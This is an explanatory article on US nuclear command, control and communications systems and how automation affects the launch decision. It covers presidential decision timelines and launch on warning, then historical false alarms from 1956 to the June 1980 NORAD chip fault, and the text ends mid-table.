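# Nuclear command, control, communications and intelligence systems, and how automation changes the decision to launch

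## The parts of a nuclear command system and the path to a launch order

Nuclear command, control, communications and intelligence (C3I) systems are the sensors, computers, command posts, communications links and procedures through which a government learns of a nuclear attack, decides how to respond and directs its nuclear forces. The US government calls these systems nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), a term that includes the warning sensors. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), some estimates put the US total at 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, and the Congressional Budget Office expects maintaining and modernising them to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

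Computers have done part of this work since the 1950s, and people have argued for nearly as long about how much more they should do. The argument was most heated in the 1980s, when President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a missile defence that computers would largely run. Artificial intelligence has revived it in the 2020s. The steps under debate can all take place within half an hour.

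Strategic theorists tend to take that chain for granted. Carter (1985) pointed out in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War* that a threat to retaliate assumes orders can still reach the weapons after an enemy has destroyed the capital, and that a threat to retaliate in proportion also assumes leaders know how large the attack was.

### Who can give the order

In the United States, only the president can make the release decision, which permits the use of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper. The president may ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's note on launch authority. Officers must follow legal orders. According to the same note, doubts about an order's legality are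 more likely to lead to consultation, and perhaps a changed order, than to a refusal.

On paper, Russia's arrangements resemble those of the United States. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes both countries as running vast systems under a single decision-maker. The difference analysts usually report is that the Russian defence minister and the chief of the General Staff have communications briefcases of their own. It is not clear from public information whether a president's order could reach the forces without the participation of at least one of them. India and Pakistan differ more from the American model, since each puts its weapons under a collective body that the prime minister chairs.

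### The functions and what performs them

Official lists of NC3 functions vary in wording. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* names situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. The table below uses the list in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of US nuclear policy, because it follows the course of an attack more closely. The components in the table come from the Department of Defense, the Congressional Research Service and *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2019), written by a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear programmes.

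| Function | What it involves | Main US components |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, warning and attack characterisation | Registering launches, predicting where warheads will land, judging whether the attack is real | Infrared satellites, early warning radars, nuclear detonation sensors, the warning centre of the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) |
| Planning | Preparing strike options in advance and adapting them in a crisis | US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), working with the defense secretary and the Joint Staff |
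| Conferencing | Connecting the president with commanders and advisers | The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, STRATCOM's operations centre in Nebraska, E-4B command aircraft |
| Receiving and issuing the president's order | Confirming the president's identity, writing the order, sending it | The Pentagon centre or an alternate, hardened satellites, landlines, E-6B relay aircraft |
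| Directing and managing forces | Carrying out, stopping or recalling operations; keeping forces ready | Missile launch centres, submarines, bombers, and the E-6B as a backup launch post |

Several of these components have more than one use. The hardened satellites, a constellation called Advanced Extremely High Frequency, carry conventional military traffic as well as nuclear orders. Some of the radars that warn of a nuclear attack are also part of US missile defences, an overlap that was central to the arguments over SDI.

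The aircraft back up the fixed command posts, whose locations are known. The E-4B is a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could run a war if the ground centres were lost, and the Department of Defense always keeps one ready to take off within minutes. The E-6B relays orders to submarines, stands in for STRATCOM's headquarters, and can launch the Minuteman III, the American land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), if the underground crews cannot.

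### From a satellite signal to the missile crews

Warning of a missile attack begins when infrared sensors on satellites detect the hot plume a missile trails during its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight while the engines burn. The current US satellites, the Space-Based Infrared System, are in geosynchronous and highly elliptical orbits. Blair (2019) estimates in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* that first detection comes about one minute after launch. Bruce Blair had been a missile launch officer before becoming a critic of US launch policy, and his timeline is the most detailed public one, though it is an outsider's estimate.

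The data go at once to the warning crews at NORAD, which the United States and Canada run jointly, and to STRATCOM and the Pentagon. The official process then has four steps, starting with surveillance, which covers detecting, processing and reporting the event. Correlation combines reports from different sensors with intelligence on any hostile activity. Warning uses automated displays, but operators also hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to check that the information is valid. Assessment estimates how likely it is that an attack is in progress, using both the sensor data and the NORAD commander's judgment. According to Blair, the warning crews report an initial level of confidence (none, medium or high) by the fourth minute. World events also matter, because a report of a massive strike is less believable on a quiet day than in the middle of a war.

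Satellites of this type lose the missile when its engines stop. The next evidence comes from large ground radars in California, Massachusetts, North Dakota, Alaska, Greenland and Britain, which pick up the warheads in mid-flight. Blair expects this between minutes 10 and 15, and Harvey between minutes 10 and 20. Waiting for the radar data makes it possible to apply dual phenomenology, the rule that two kinds of sensor working on different physical principles should confirm an attack. A glare that fools an infrared detector will not normally produce a radar track as well. But both streams of data end up in computers and on displays further down the line, and a fault there can cause a false warning even though the sensors are independent. In 1980 a faulty component in a NORAD data processor generated warnings of an attack that no sensor had detected.

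As the evidence accumulates, a series of telephone conferences brings in more people. Around 1980 there were three formal levels. Duty officers at the command posts opened a missile display conference to examine a sensor report that might indicate a threat. If they could not dismiss it, a threat assessment conference brought in senior commanders and allowed first precautions, such as readying bombers for take-off. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president. In its current account, the Department of Defense mentions only an "emergency communications conference" in which the president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff receive the assessment.

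In Blair's timeline, staff reach the president and the available advisers between minutes 4 and 9. The STRATCOM commander then takes about a minute to explain the threat, the response options and their expected consequences, and to make a recommendation. Blair's footnotes describe a less orderly conference than official accounts do. In both exercises and real events, senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, and those who do join only listen unless the president asks for their views. Which command notifies the president and which gives the briefing can depend on who is available and on personal rapport.

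Most of the president's options are planned in advance. A military aide who stays close to the president carries a satchel, the "football", which reportedly contains a book of war plans. The president picks one or, if there is time, asks STRATCOM to draw up an alternative. To give the order, the president reads out codes from an identity card, the "biscuit", and the officers at the other end check them. Harvey's list of people who could receive the order includes the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the STRATCOM commander, but also a less senior officer, the colonel on duty in the Pentagon that day.

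That officer's staff turn the decision into an emergency action message, the short text that carries a launch order to the forces. Blair compares its length to half a tweet. It contains the time of launch, the option to execute, the codes that unlock the weapons, and codes that let the crews verify the message. Blair also says he personally knows of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly sent a practice launch order as a real one, but he gives no date and cites no document.

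In the launch centre the crew hears an alarm and then the coded message. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*, officers on the older Minuteman II verified the message, then unlocked a small red steel safe above the deputy commander's panel, and the whole launch sequence took less than five minutes. Blair estimates that today's crews need two minutes to authenticate the order, set the targets, unlock the missiles and transmit the launch signals, and that the missiles take five more to leave their silos in a pre-programmed salvo. Nobody can call an ICBM back after launch, but Carter describes bombers flying to waiting areas and turning for home if no order comes, so they do not attack if communications fail.

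### How many minutes are left

Suppose that a Russian ICBM takes 30 minutes to reach its target. Suppose also that the president wants radar confirmation before deciding, and wants the US missiles out of their silos before the first warhead lands. The time for deliberation is then

D = F − C − B − E

where F is the flight time, C the minute at which radar confirms the attack, B the time needed to brief the president on that confirmation, and E the time from the president's decision until the last missile has gone. Blair's steps after the decision add up to ten minutes. With radar confirmation at minute 15 and one minute for the briefing, D = 30 − 15 − 1 − 10 = 4 minutes.

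| Minute | Event | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Missile launch | Starting point |
| 1 | Infrared satellite detects the plume | Blair |
| 4 | Warning crews report their first level of confidence | Blair |
| 4–10 | Staff reach the president; STRATCOM briefs on threat and options | Blair |
| 15 | Radar confirms the attack | Assumed; published estimates run from 10 to 20 |
| 16 | President has the confirmed assessment | Assumed: one minute |
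| 16–20 | Deliberation with confirmed evidence | Remainder |
| 20 | Latest moment to decide | Calculated: 30 − 10 |
| 20–23 | Staff verify the president's identity and send the message | Blair's durations, moved to the later start |
| 23–25 | Crews authenticate the message and transmit launch signals | As above |
| 25–30 | Missiles leave their silos | As above |
| 30 | First warheads detonate | Assumed; Blair gives 27 to 30 |

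The four-minute estimate depends on the assumed timings. If the first warheads arrive at minute 27, one minute remains. If the radars confirm the attack at minute 20, the latest moment to decide has already come, and the president must act on satellite evidence or not at all. According to a 1975 report by the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, published by the National Security Archive (2019), Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a decision. With this shorter value for E, and assuming the whole force is safely away by then, the president has seven minutes to decide.

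Published estimates of the president's decision time cover much the same range. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts think the president would have less than 10 minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. The timeline on the website of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-governmental organisation, gives the president two to three minutes at best. In Blair's timeline, the president deliberates from minute 10 to minute 17, and the radar report arrives partway through. Part of the disagreement is therefore about when to start the clock, and whether thinking about an unconfirmed attack counts as deliberation.

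A missile launched from a submarine leaves too little time for this sequence. The Congressional Research Service gives such missiles about half the flight time of an ICBM, so F is about 15 minutes. If execution takes ten minutes, the president must decide by minute 5, one minute after the warning crews first report. Carter put the flight time from a submarine just off the US coast at 10 minutes or less, so the president would have to decide by the moment of launch at the latest. With RAND's figure of seven minutes for execution, the two deadlines move to minutes 8 and 3. All four deadlines pass before the STRATCOM commander finishes briefing the president, which happens at minute 10 in Blair's account, even with no time allowed for radar confirmation.

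In the mid-1980s, Carter expected Soviet submarine-launched warheads to land 10 to 20 minutes before the Soviet ICBMs accurate enough to destroy silos. Submarines were therefore not expected to catch the whole American ICBM force in its silos. Their natural targets were bomber bases, command aircraft on the runway, and Washington, so they first threatened the president's ability to give any order. Harvey considers the hardest case of the Cold War to have been a low-flying cruise missile fired at Washington from a quiet submarine near the east coast, with little or no warning and an attack on the ICBMs right behind it. He writes that "we never adequately solved this problem."

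### Launch on warning and riding out an attack

Counting the minutes matters to a government that wants the option of launching before it is hit. Launch on warning means launching in response to sensor reports, before any attacking warhead has detonated. Some writers use "launch under attack" to mean the same thing, while others reserve it for a launch that follows stronger confirmation. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, uses "employ before destruction" because both other terms carry unwelcome associations. The alternative is to ride out an attack, which means absorbing the strike and retaliating only once detonations have confirmed it.

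The United States keeps both options, launching under attack and riding the attack out. According to Chambers and colleagues, successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch at tactical warning, and have arranged the forces so that there would be little pressure to do it in most circumstances. In 2013 President Obama directed the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launch under attack while retaining the option. Riding out an attack has also become easier to contemplate. Each US ICBM now carries one warhead instead of the three or ten that were once typical, which makes a silo a less valuable target, and a growing share of the warheads is at sea in submarines that an enemy cannot currently find. The submarines do not need to fire quickly, and in Blair's account they start at minute 35, after the first Russian warheads have landed.

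Defenders of the prompt option value it because an attacker can never count on destroying the ICBMs on the ground. Chambers and colleagues recommended keeping it for that reason. However, waiting for a second kind of sensor to confirm an attack, as dual phenomenology requires, uses up time needed for a prompt launch. A longer wait makes the evidence more certain but reduces the number of missiles that can still be launched before they are hit.

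### Positive and negative control

Military planners want the links between leaders and weapons to provide both positive control, the assurance that weapons will be used when properly ordered, and negative control, the assurance that they will not be used otherwise. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, give the shorthand "always/never" for these two requirements.

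Negative control works by adding conditions to the handling and use of nuclear weapons. Two people must be present for any task involving a warhead, and many weapons will not arm without an enabling code that the crew must receive from higher command. These conditions can also prevent a lawful launch, for example if an attack kills the people who hold the codes or cuts the link needed to send them. The usual remedies are to hand out the codes earlier, allow more people to issue orders, or shorten the checks. All of these make a response more certain, but they also make a mistaken or unauthorised launch easier.

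Positive and negative control do not always conflict. A better radio link to submarines strengthens positive control without weakening safeguards against unauthorized use, and Chambers and colleagues note that some warhead safety features have reduced accidents while improving military effectiveness. The trade-off is most severe when time is short or the command system is a target, because every check then requires minutes or people that the attack may take away.

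### How the system shapes the choice

A president with four minutes to decide must rely on the information and options the system supplies. Carter thought warning data might be most important after the warheads had landed, because the sensor record could be the president's only clear indication of the attack's size and targets. Without it, the president could not choose a fitting response. The president depends just as much on options prepared beforehand. Harvey calls the Cold War decision a "multiple choice test", since a president could hardly have chosen a response that nobody had planned. His list of questions a president would have asked in a surprise attack includes which of four retaliatory strikes the adviser recommends.

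Chambers and colleagues object to this picture of a fast track from warning to launch. They describe a loop in which officials go back and forth between assessing the situation and working out responses. An order to use nuclear weapons is one possible result, with no presumption in its favour. They consider a massive surprise attack the least likely case and think a regional war in which an enemy has used a few nuclear weapons is more probable, with hours or days to decide. Their account seems right for the cases they think likely. Harvey, who shares their view of modern conflict, concludes that a president would then want far more information, and wider consultation with allies and perhaps with the enemy, than a system built for speed was designed to support. When there are only minutes to decide, officials have no time to repeat the loop, and the decision depends mostly on the first assessment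 and the prepared options.

A command system can also be unreliable even when each step works fairly well. Carter illustrated this with a limited nuclear exchange that goes as theory predicts only if eight steps in a row work, from the attackers striking the targets their leaders intended, through American sensing, interpretation and response, to the Soviet order to stand down. He assumed that each step had a 90 per cent chance of going right. The chance that all eight do is then 0.9⁸, or 43 per cent, so the war would more often than not take a course that neither side's doctrine foresaw. This is not an estimate of the real odds, because the 90 per cent is arbitrary and real steps would not fail independently.

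### Four things a machine can take over

"Automating nuclear command" can mean automating any of at least four different jobs, and much confusion comes from using evidence about one job to argue about another.

Sensing means collecting signals and converting them into reports of an event. Machines have to do this because no human observer can watch for missile plumes from orbit, and hardly anyone objects to automating it.

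Interpreting the reports means deciding whether a heat source is a missile, whether two tracks belong to the same object, and whether the pattern is an attack. Computers already correlate the data and predict where warheads will fall, but the official procedure leaves the final assessment to commanders, who can ask whether a technically flawless report makes sense. Saltini and colleagues expect artificial intelligence to be used in interpretation and decision support before other parts of the command system.

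A machine that recommends would rank the available responses or assemble new ones, work that the STRATCOM commander and the planning staff do now. The release decision would still legally belong to the president, but a president with four minutes to decide may have no practical way to test the machine's advice.

Execution is everything that follows the decision: composing, sending and checking the order, unlocking the weapons, and firing them. Much of the transmission is already electronic, but crews still authenticate the order and turn it into launch signals. Faster execution would give the president more time to decide. Cutting Blair's ten minutes of execution to seven would extend deliberation from four minutes to seven, without changing how anyone judges whether there is an attack. A machine that could launch without a person's release decision would differ from faster execution because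 it would also have to interpret the warning and choose the response.

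## Computers, war plans and delegated authority, 1950s to 1970s

Between the 1950s and the 1970s, American officials began to settle much of the launch decision years before any crisis. Engineers specified what a computer should treat as an attack, war planners matched weapons to targets, and presidents signed instructions for commanders to follow if the president died. These preparations saved minutes, but they relied on assumptions that nobody might have time to re-examine during a crisis.

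According to Larsen (2019) in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, the United States lacked even a rudimentary command system until the late 1950s, and in the middle of the decade its bomber bases would have received their orders over commercial telephone lines and long-range radio. The armed forces also did not fully control the bombs. The historian Maloney (2026) explains in *A hammer on a gigantic pistol being pulled back* that custodians from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission held the nuclear cores. An emergency release required an authenticated conference call between the commission's chairman, the defense secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

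### The night of 5 November 1956

Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, repeats the strategist Paul Bracken's account of a night when four warning reports reached American commanders. Soviet troops were crushing the uprising in Hungary, British and French forces had just landed in Egypt, and Moscow had sent London and Paris letters that hinted at rocket attacks. The reports described unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet-built MiG-15 fighters over Syria, a British bomber down in Syria, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster, an aide to President Eisenhower, reportedly feared that the combination would set off NATO's war plan, which called for a single massive nuclear attack.

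According to Bracken, all four had innocent explanations. The supposed jets were a flock of swans, the MiGs were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical failure, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise.

The explanation of the bomber is wrong. Maloney writes that the aircraft, a Royal Air Force Canberra on reconnaissance, was shot down over Syria. *Canberra Down!* (Nicolle, 2003) calls it the only British or French aircraft that enemy fighters destroyed in the war, and dates the loss to the last day of the conflict, 6 November. A report of the loss could hardly have arrived on the night of the 5th. At least one of the four reports was therefore substantially true, and the four probably did not arrive as close together as in the story.

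The official response is better documented than the coincidence. On 6 November the Joint Chiefs proposed 13 measures to raise readiness. Eisenhower approved all of them except the forward deployment of the tanker aircraft that refuelled the nuclear bombers. The Joint Chiefs' message to commanders that day cited the Soviet letters, asked for special vigilance and ruled out a general alert. The State Department's *Anglo-French Assault On the Canal Zone; the Threat of Soviet Intervention* notes that no memorandum was found of the meeting where Eisenhower considered the proposals, so it is harder to establish what was said there.

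The 1956 episode is evidence that unrelated reports can look like one plan when people already expect an attack, even if the reports arrive by telephone and telegram. No machine combined the reports, and several people had to agree before the bombers could even receive complete weapons. Bracken took the episode as an early sign that large electronic warning networks could generate a crisis momentum of their own, which is a broader conclusion than the evidence supports.

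Not all the alarming signals that month were coincidences. In Maloney's account, more than 20 Soviet aircraft flew deep into the Arctic on 19 and 20 November, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers, sent 72 of them north around the end of the month, about half carrying nuclear weapons. He reads both as deliberate signals, which means an analyst would have been wrong to dismiss every warning as a false alarm.

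### Rules written into the warning computers

The first large attempt to have computers assemble such reports was the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), an air-defence network that began operating in 1958. Radars sent their data over telephone lines to regional direction centres, where a computer combined them into aircraft tracks. Operators compared the tracks with known flight plans, and the computer calculated courses for interceptors, which it could steer by radio. Officers at the centres used these results to fight the local air battle, while a summary went to NORAD. The system was only semi-automatic because people still identified the targets and assigned the weapons.

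SAGE dealt with bombers, which took hours to arrive, but missiles took about half an hour. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) had to detect them from sites at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an official Air Defense Command study, reports that the Air Force shelved the idea for BMEWS in 1955 because of its estimated $1.3 billion cost and revived it within weeks of Sputnik's launch in 1957.

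At Thule and Clear, antennas larger than a football field projected two flat fans of radar energy, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. A rising missile would cross the lower fan and then the upper one. A computer could use the missile's position and speed at the crossings to calculate its trajectory and predict its point of impact to within 300 miles. According to Ray, this gave 15 to 37 minutes of warning.

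The display at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed the calculated launch and impact areas, the minutes until the next impact, an index summarising the threat, and the condition of the radar sites. From the start, nearly all of this information also went simultaneously to three command posts in the Pentagon and to SAC in Nebraska, which would carry out the retaliation. Air-defence officers had proposed the radars, but SAC had made its support for the project conditional on being one of the main recipients of the data.

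The Air Force's 1957 requirement called for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, but it evidently did not cover the moon. On 5 October 1960, four days after Thule began initial operations, the moon rose through the radar fans and triggered a warning.

Borning and Wright (*The Moon and Nuclear War*, 2015) both describe a warning of a massive Soviet attack with a certainty of 99.9 per cent. Ray's history records an alarm at level five, the highest at the time, but gives no percentage. The figure may be somebody's translation of that level into a probability. Although the computer's rules classified the moon as a severe threat, Ray reports that NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because no predicted impact points followed it.

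A radar measures distance by the delay of an echo. An echo from an object at the Thule antennas' estimated maximum range of 2,500 nautical miles returns in about 0.03 seconds, while one from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds. By then the radar has sent out many more pulses, and the moon's echo can be mistaken for a later pulse returning from a much closer object. The moon also took 20 minutes to climb from the lower fan to the upper, far longer than a missile would.

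Thule also lacked a separate tracking radar, which the designers had intended to reduce false alarms. A spending limit had removed it from the first phase, and construction of one began only that month.

Engineers stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. Then vehicles driving near the antennas and test equipment set off more false reports, but these crossed only one of the two radar fans and caused little reaction. Satellites and their debris were harder to dismiss because they crossed both, and a correction for them followed in July 1961. The designers learned of each innocent cause when it triggered the system. Improving a warning computer this way can work as long as people have time to catch the errors that occur before each correction.

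### Infrared satellites

Radars in the Arctic could not detect a missile until it had climbed above their horizon. The Defense Support Program's infrared satellites, first launched in 1970, could detect it sooner. Ground stations used the satellites' signals to calculate the number of missiles and their trajectories, which helped analysts tell a test from an attack. NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon received the results. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) puts the satellites' warning time at 25 to 30 minutes, compared with about 15 for the BMEWS radars.

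The additional ten minutes or more allowed time for radar confirmation or for launch on warning, an option that critics and defenders argued over at the end of the decade. In 1972 NORAD also began linking its separate warning systems into one computer network in Colorado, which became a shared point of failure for the satellites and the radars.

### The war plan as a decision made in advance

Faster warning was of little use to a president who had no response prepared. The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), which Eisenhower approved in late 1960 and which took effect in 1961, combined the nuclear targets of the Air Force and the Navy in one plan. According to the National Security Archive, the commanders of the nuclear forces had assumed since the mid-1950s that they would need to strike first if they learned of Soviet preparations for an attack, and the first SIOP was consistent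 with that assumption.

The planners chose the targets, assigned weapons to each, and timed the flights so that one American warhead would not destroy another and bombers would not fly into explosions. The plan was hard to alter because removing one country or class of target could upset the timing of attacks elsewhere. The first version covered China and Eastern Europe as well as the Soviet Union. Its 14 options differed mainly in how much of the force would be ready, so a president who decided to attack had very little say over which countries to attack.

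Later administrations made the plan more flexible. Under President Kennedy, planners made it possible to hold back attacks on some countries and on cities, and in 1974 the Nixon administration ordered more limited options. These changes added answers to the "multiple choice test" that Harvey describes, but planners still had to write each answer in advance, based on a guess about what the crisis would be.

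Planners can argue over a prepared plan for months, run calculations, and submit it to civilian review, none of which is possible in a four-minute deliberation. But the plan is based on their expectations. If an actual attack does not fit them, the president can choose the least unsuitable option or reject every option, and has almost no time to work out which is better. Writing the choice into software has the same advantages and the same weakness. The important difference is that the SIOP did nothing until a person ordered it.

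### Authority for commanders who might outlive the president

Warning and plans would not help if a surprise attack killed the president, so Eisenhower delegated authority in advance. In 1956 he authorised commanders to use nuclear weapons in air defence under stated conditions. He widened the authority in 1957, and in December 1959 he issued detailed instructions to a small group of senior commanders. They could use nuclear weapons if an attack was under way and there was no time, or no means, to get a decision from the president.

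Eisenhower's advance authorization formally preserved the rule that only the president could release nuclear weapons, since he had made the decision himself, though years early and with conditions attached. In practice, an officer would have to judge whether those conditions had been met, including whether an attack was under way and whether the president was really out of reach. Lost communications could be a sign of war or only of a technical failure, such as a broken cable.

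The arrangement gave up some negative control so that an enemy could not prevent retaliation by destroying Washington. Like the SIOP, it also rested on outdated premises. In October 1968 advisers told President Johnson that the standing instructions required a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing, even if the attack had been accidental or non-nuclear. This requirement, which the advisers found by rereading the document in peacetime, had stood for years and might have led the United States to destroy a country with no part in the war. Johnson approved new instructions that tied the response more closely to the nature of the attack and to the country responsible.

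Delegation is often compared with automation, since both allow weapons to be launched without a president's decision at the time. A program applies its conditions as written unless an operator stops it, whereas a commander with delegated authority can still hesitate, ask for another report, or notice that the instructions were not written for the situation. However, a commander who has lost most communications and expects to die within minutes may struggle to do any of this.

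### The command network and the Prime Target exercise

All these arrangements depended on communications. In 1962 the Defense Department named its collection of sensors, command posts, computers and communications links the Worldwide Military Command and Control System (WWMCCS, pronounced "wimex"). *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (Pearson, 2000) repeatedly describes it as a loose federation. The Army, Navy and Air Force each paid for their own parts and designed them for their own needs, and government auditors examining its data-processing programme could find nobody who understood the whole of it.

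The regional commands and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon were to use the computers for tasks such as storing and updating military plans and reporting on the state of the forces. In the 1970s the department tried to connect the computers in a network so that headquarters could exchange files and hold written conferences during a crisis. But it had chosen Honeywell machines designed for batch processing, in which a computer works through queued jobs one after another, and a network requires machines that respond immediately to many users. In an early test in 1975, about half the communications failed.

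The prototype's best-known trial was Prime Target 77, a military exercise in March 1977. Six sites took part, and four of them kept statistics.

| Command | Attempts to use the network | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Command | 124 | 54 | 44% |
| Atlantic Command | 295 | 132 | 45% |
| Tactical Air Command | 63 | 44 | 70% |
| Readiness Command | 290 | 247 | 85% |
| Total | 772 | 477 | 62% |

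The total is the source of the widely repeated claim that the American command system worked only 38 per cent of the time. The figure is correct, but it describes a prototype computer network, not all of WWMCCS or the separate channels that would have carried a launch order. Excluding one site, Readiness Command, raises the success rate to 52 per cent (252 of 482 attempts), which is still very poor for a system that commanders were supposed to use in an emergency.

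How the network failed may be more important than how often it failed. Pearson reports that once the headquarters were connected, when one site went down the others seemed to go down with it, so the connection had created a common-cause failure. Engineers later found that thunderstorms could disable the machines linking each site to the network, and that emergency software patches contained errors of their own.

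John Bradley, an engineer at the agency responsible, took his concerns to the National Security Council staff that April. The agency fired him two months later, and in July the Joint Chiefs approved the network's move towards full operation. Making the system operational with its hardware and software unchanged was harder to defend than running it as an experiment, though supporters could argue that a prototype is supposed to reveal faults and that developers would remove them gradually.

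### Safeguard and the release of defensive nuclear weapons

Safeguard, a missile defence that the Army built in North Dakota to protect ICBM silos, combined warning computers, advance authority and short deadlines. It became operational in 1975. Its interceptors carried nuclear warheads because guidance at the time could not reliably bring them close enough to destroy a target by other means. This made it the first US missile defence that could not work without a nuclear release of its own. The Spartan, with a yield of several megatons, would explode above the atmosphere, and the smaller Sprint would intercept whatever got through in the last seconds before impact.

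If the site's long-range radar picked up a warhead 3,000 kilometres away, travelling at 7 kilometres a second, the warhead would arrive in about 430 seconds (3,000 ÷ 7), or a little over seven minutes. In that time the computers had to establish a track and choose an interceptor, and the interceptor had to fly out to meet the target. People could grant or withhold permission to fire, but computers had to run the engagement because no operator could have aimed or timed a Sprint by hand.

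A president could have given permission to fire Safeguard's interceptors either during an attack or in advance. Satellites and BMEWS would have reported an ICBM attack well before the North Dakota radar detected it, so a president could in principle have released the interceptors on that evidence after the briefing, which ends at minute 10 in Blair's timeline. But the president would have been considering retaliation in the same few minutes, and a missile from a nearby submarine would have left far less time. The alternative was to authorise the air-defence commander beforehand, as Eisenhower had done for nuclear weapons used against bombers. It is uncertain which arrangement applied to Safeguard during its few months of operation.

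Delegating launch authority was easier to defend for interceptors than for offensive weapons, because an interceptor fired by mistake would not land on a Soviet city and one held back too long would be useless. But a mistaken launch could set off a multi-megaton explosion in space, probably above Canada, with an electromagnetic pulse that could damage electrical equipment over a wide area. The explosion could also blind American radars when commanders most needed them, and Soviet officers might not have known what they were seeing. SDI's designers hoped to avoid part of this problem by using non-nuclear weapons, though they faced even shorter deadlines.

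The day after Safeguard became fully operational, the House of Representatives voted to shut it down, and the Army deactivated the interceptors in 1976. The Air Force took over the long-range radar, which still provides warning of missile attack.

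## False alarms and the dispute over launch on warning, 1979 to 1986

By the late 1970s, a single fault in NORAD's linked computers could make a false Soviet attack appear on screens at several command posts. This happened on 9 November 1979, and again on 3 and 6 June 1980. Officers recognised all three alarms as false, and no bombers took off. The alarms came while officials and analysts were arguing over whether the United States should be ready to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, and both sides found support in them.

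### A simulated attack on the live display

On 9 November 1979, the display at NORAD's headquarters showed a mass missile raid, with more than 200 submarine-launched missiles already in flight. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote an explanation for President Jimmy Carter, which William Odom, military aide to National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, passed on in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). According to Brown, an attack scenario meant for testing had entered the live warning system, and NORAD's staff could not tell at once that it was false.

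Officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed the inconsistencies in less than a minute. Their command posts received some sensor data directly as well as NORAD's analysis. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference, and by Brown's account it dismissed the warning within six minutes of the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's own assessment at eight minutes.

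In the meantime, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, without the president aboard. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert, while Kimball (2019) says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had a motive to reassure the president, but he wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the commands' reports, so his account is safer to rely on.

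*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports that technicians were testing software on NORAD's computers when a simulated attack moved to the regular display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure and that he could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but its superiors had refused for lack of money. It got a separate test facility in September 1980.

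Five days after the alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that such an error was "fraught with a tremendous danger." The American reply called his message inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply was needlessly insulting. He told colleagues that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

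### A faulty chip and a badly designed message

The June alarms began in a minicomputer that did no analysis. It put results from NORAD's main computers into messages for SAC, the Pentagon, its alternate command post in Maryland, and Canadian headquarters. It transmitted continuously so that the recipients would know the lines were open. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the filler messages had the same format as a report of a real attack, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. When a chip failed, it changed some of the zeros to twos at random, so that 000 missiles could become 002 or 200.

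The receiving computers could not detect the change because, as Borning points out, the designers had used none of the standard error checks. In the simplest check, the sender adds up the digits and transmits the total with them. A computer that received 200 with a total of 0 would have rejected the message. NORAD later installed a stronger check, which appends the remainder from a division and catches many errors that leave the total unchanged. This check cannot catch a fault that alters the digits before the computer calculates the remainder, so NORAD also added programs that compared each outgoing message with the data that had gone into it.

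NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and showed nothing wrong. Its staff could not see what the minicomputer was sending to everyone else.

The first sign of trouble came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the Maryland post's showed 9,000. The only response was to start a technical investigation. The alarm of 3 June lasted much longer. Its first display appeared at about 2.26 a.m. Washington time. The table combines *False Missile Alert* (US Department of Defense, 1980), a memorandum from Brown to the president, with Budura's NORAD chronology in *3/6 June False Indications* (1980).

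| Minutes after the first display | Event on 3 June 1980 |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 | SAC orders its alert crews to board their aircraft and start engines |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer opens a missile display conference; soon afterwards the screen lists 220 ICBMs as having already landed |
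| 26 | A threat assessment conference is in session; Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
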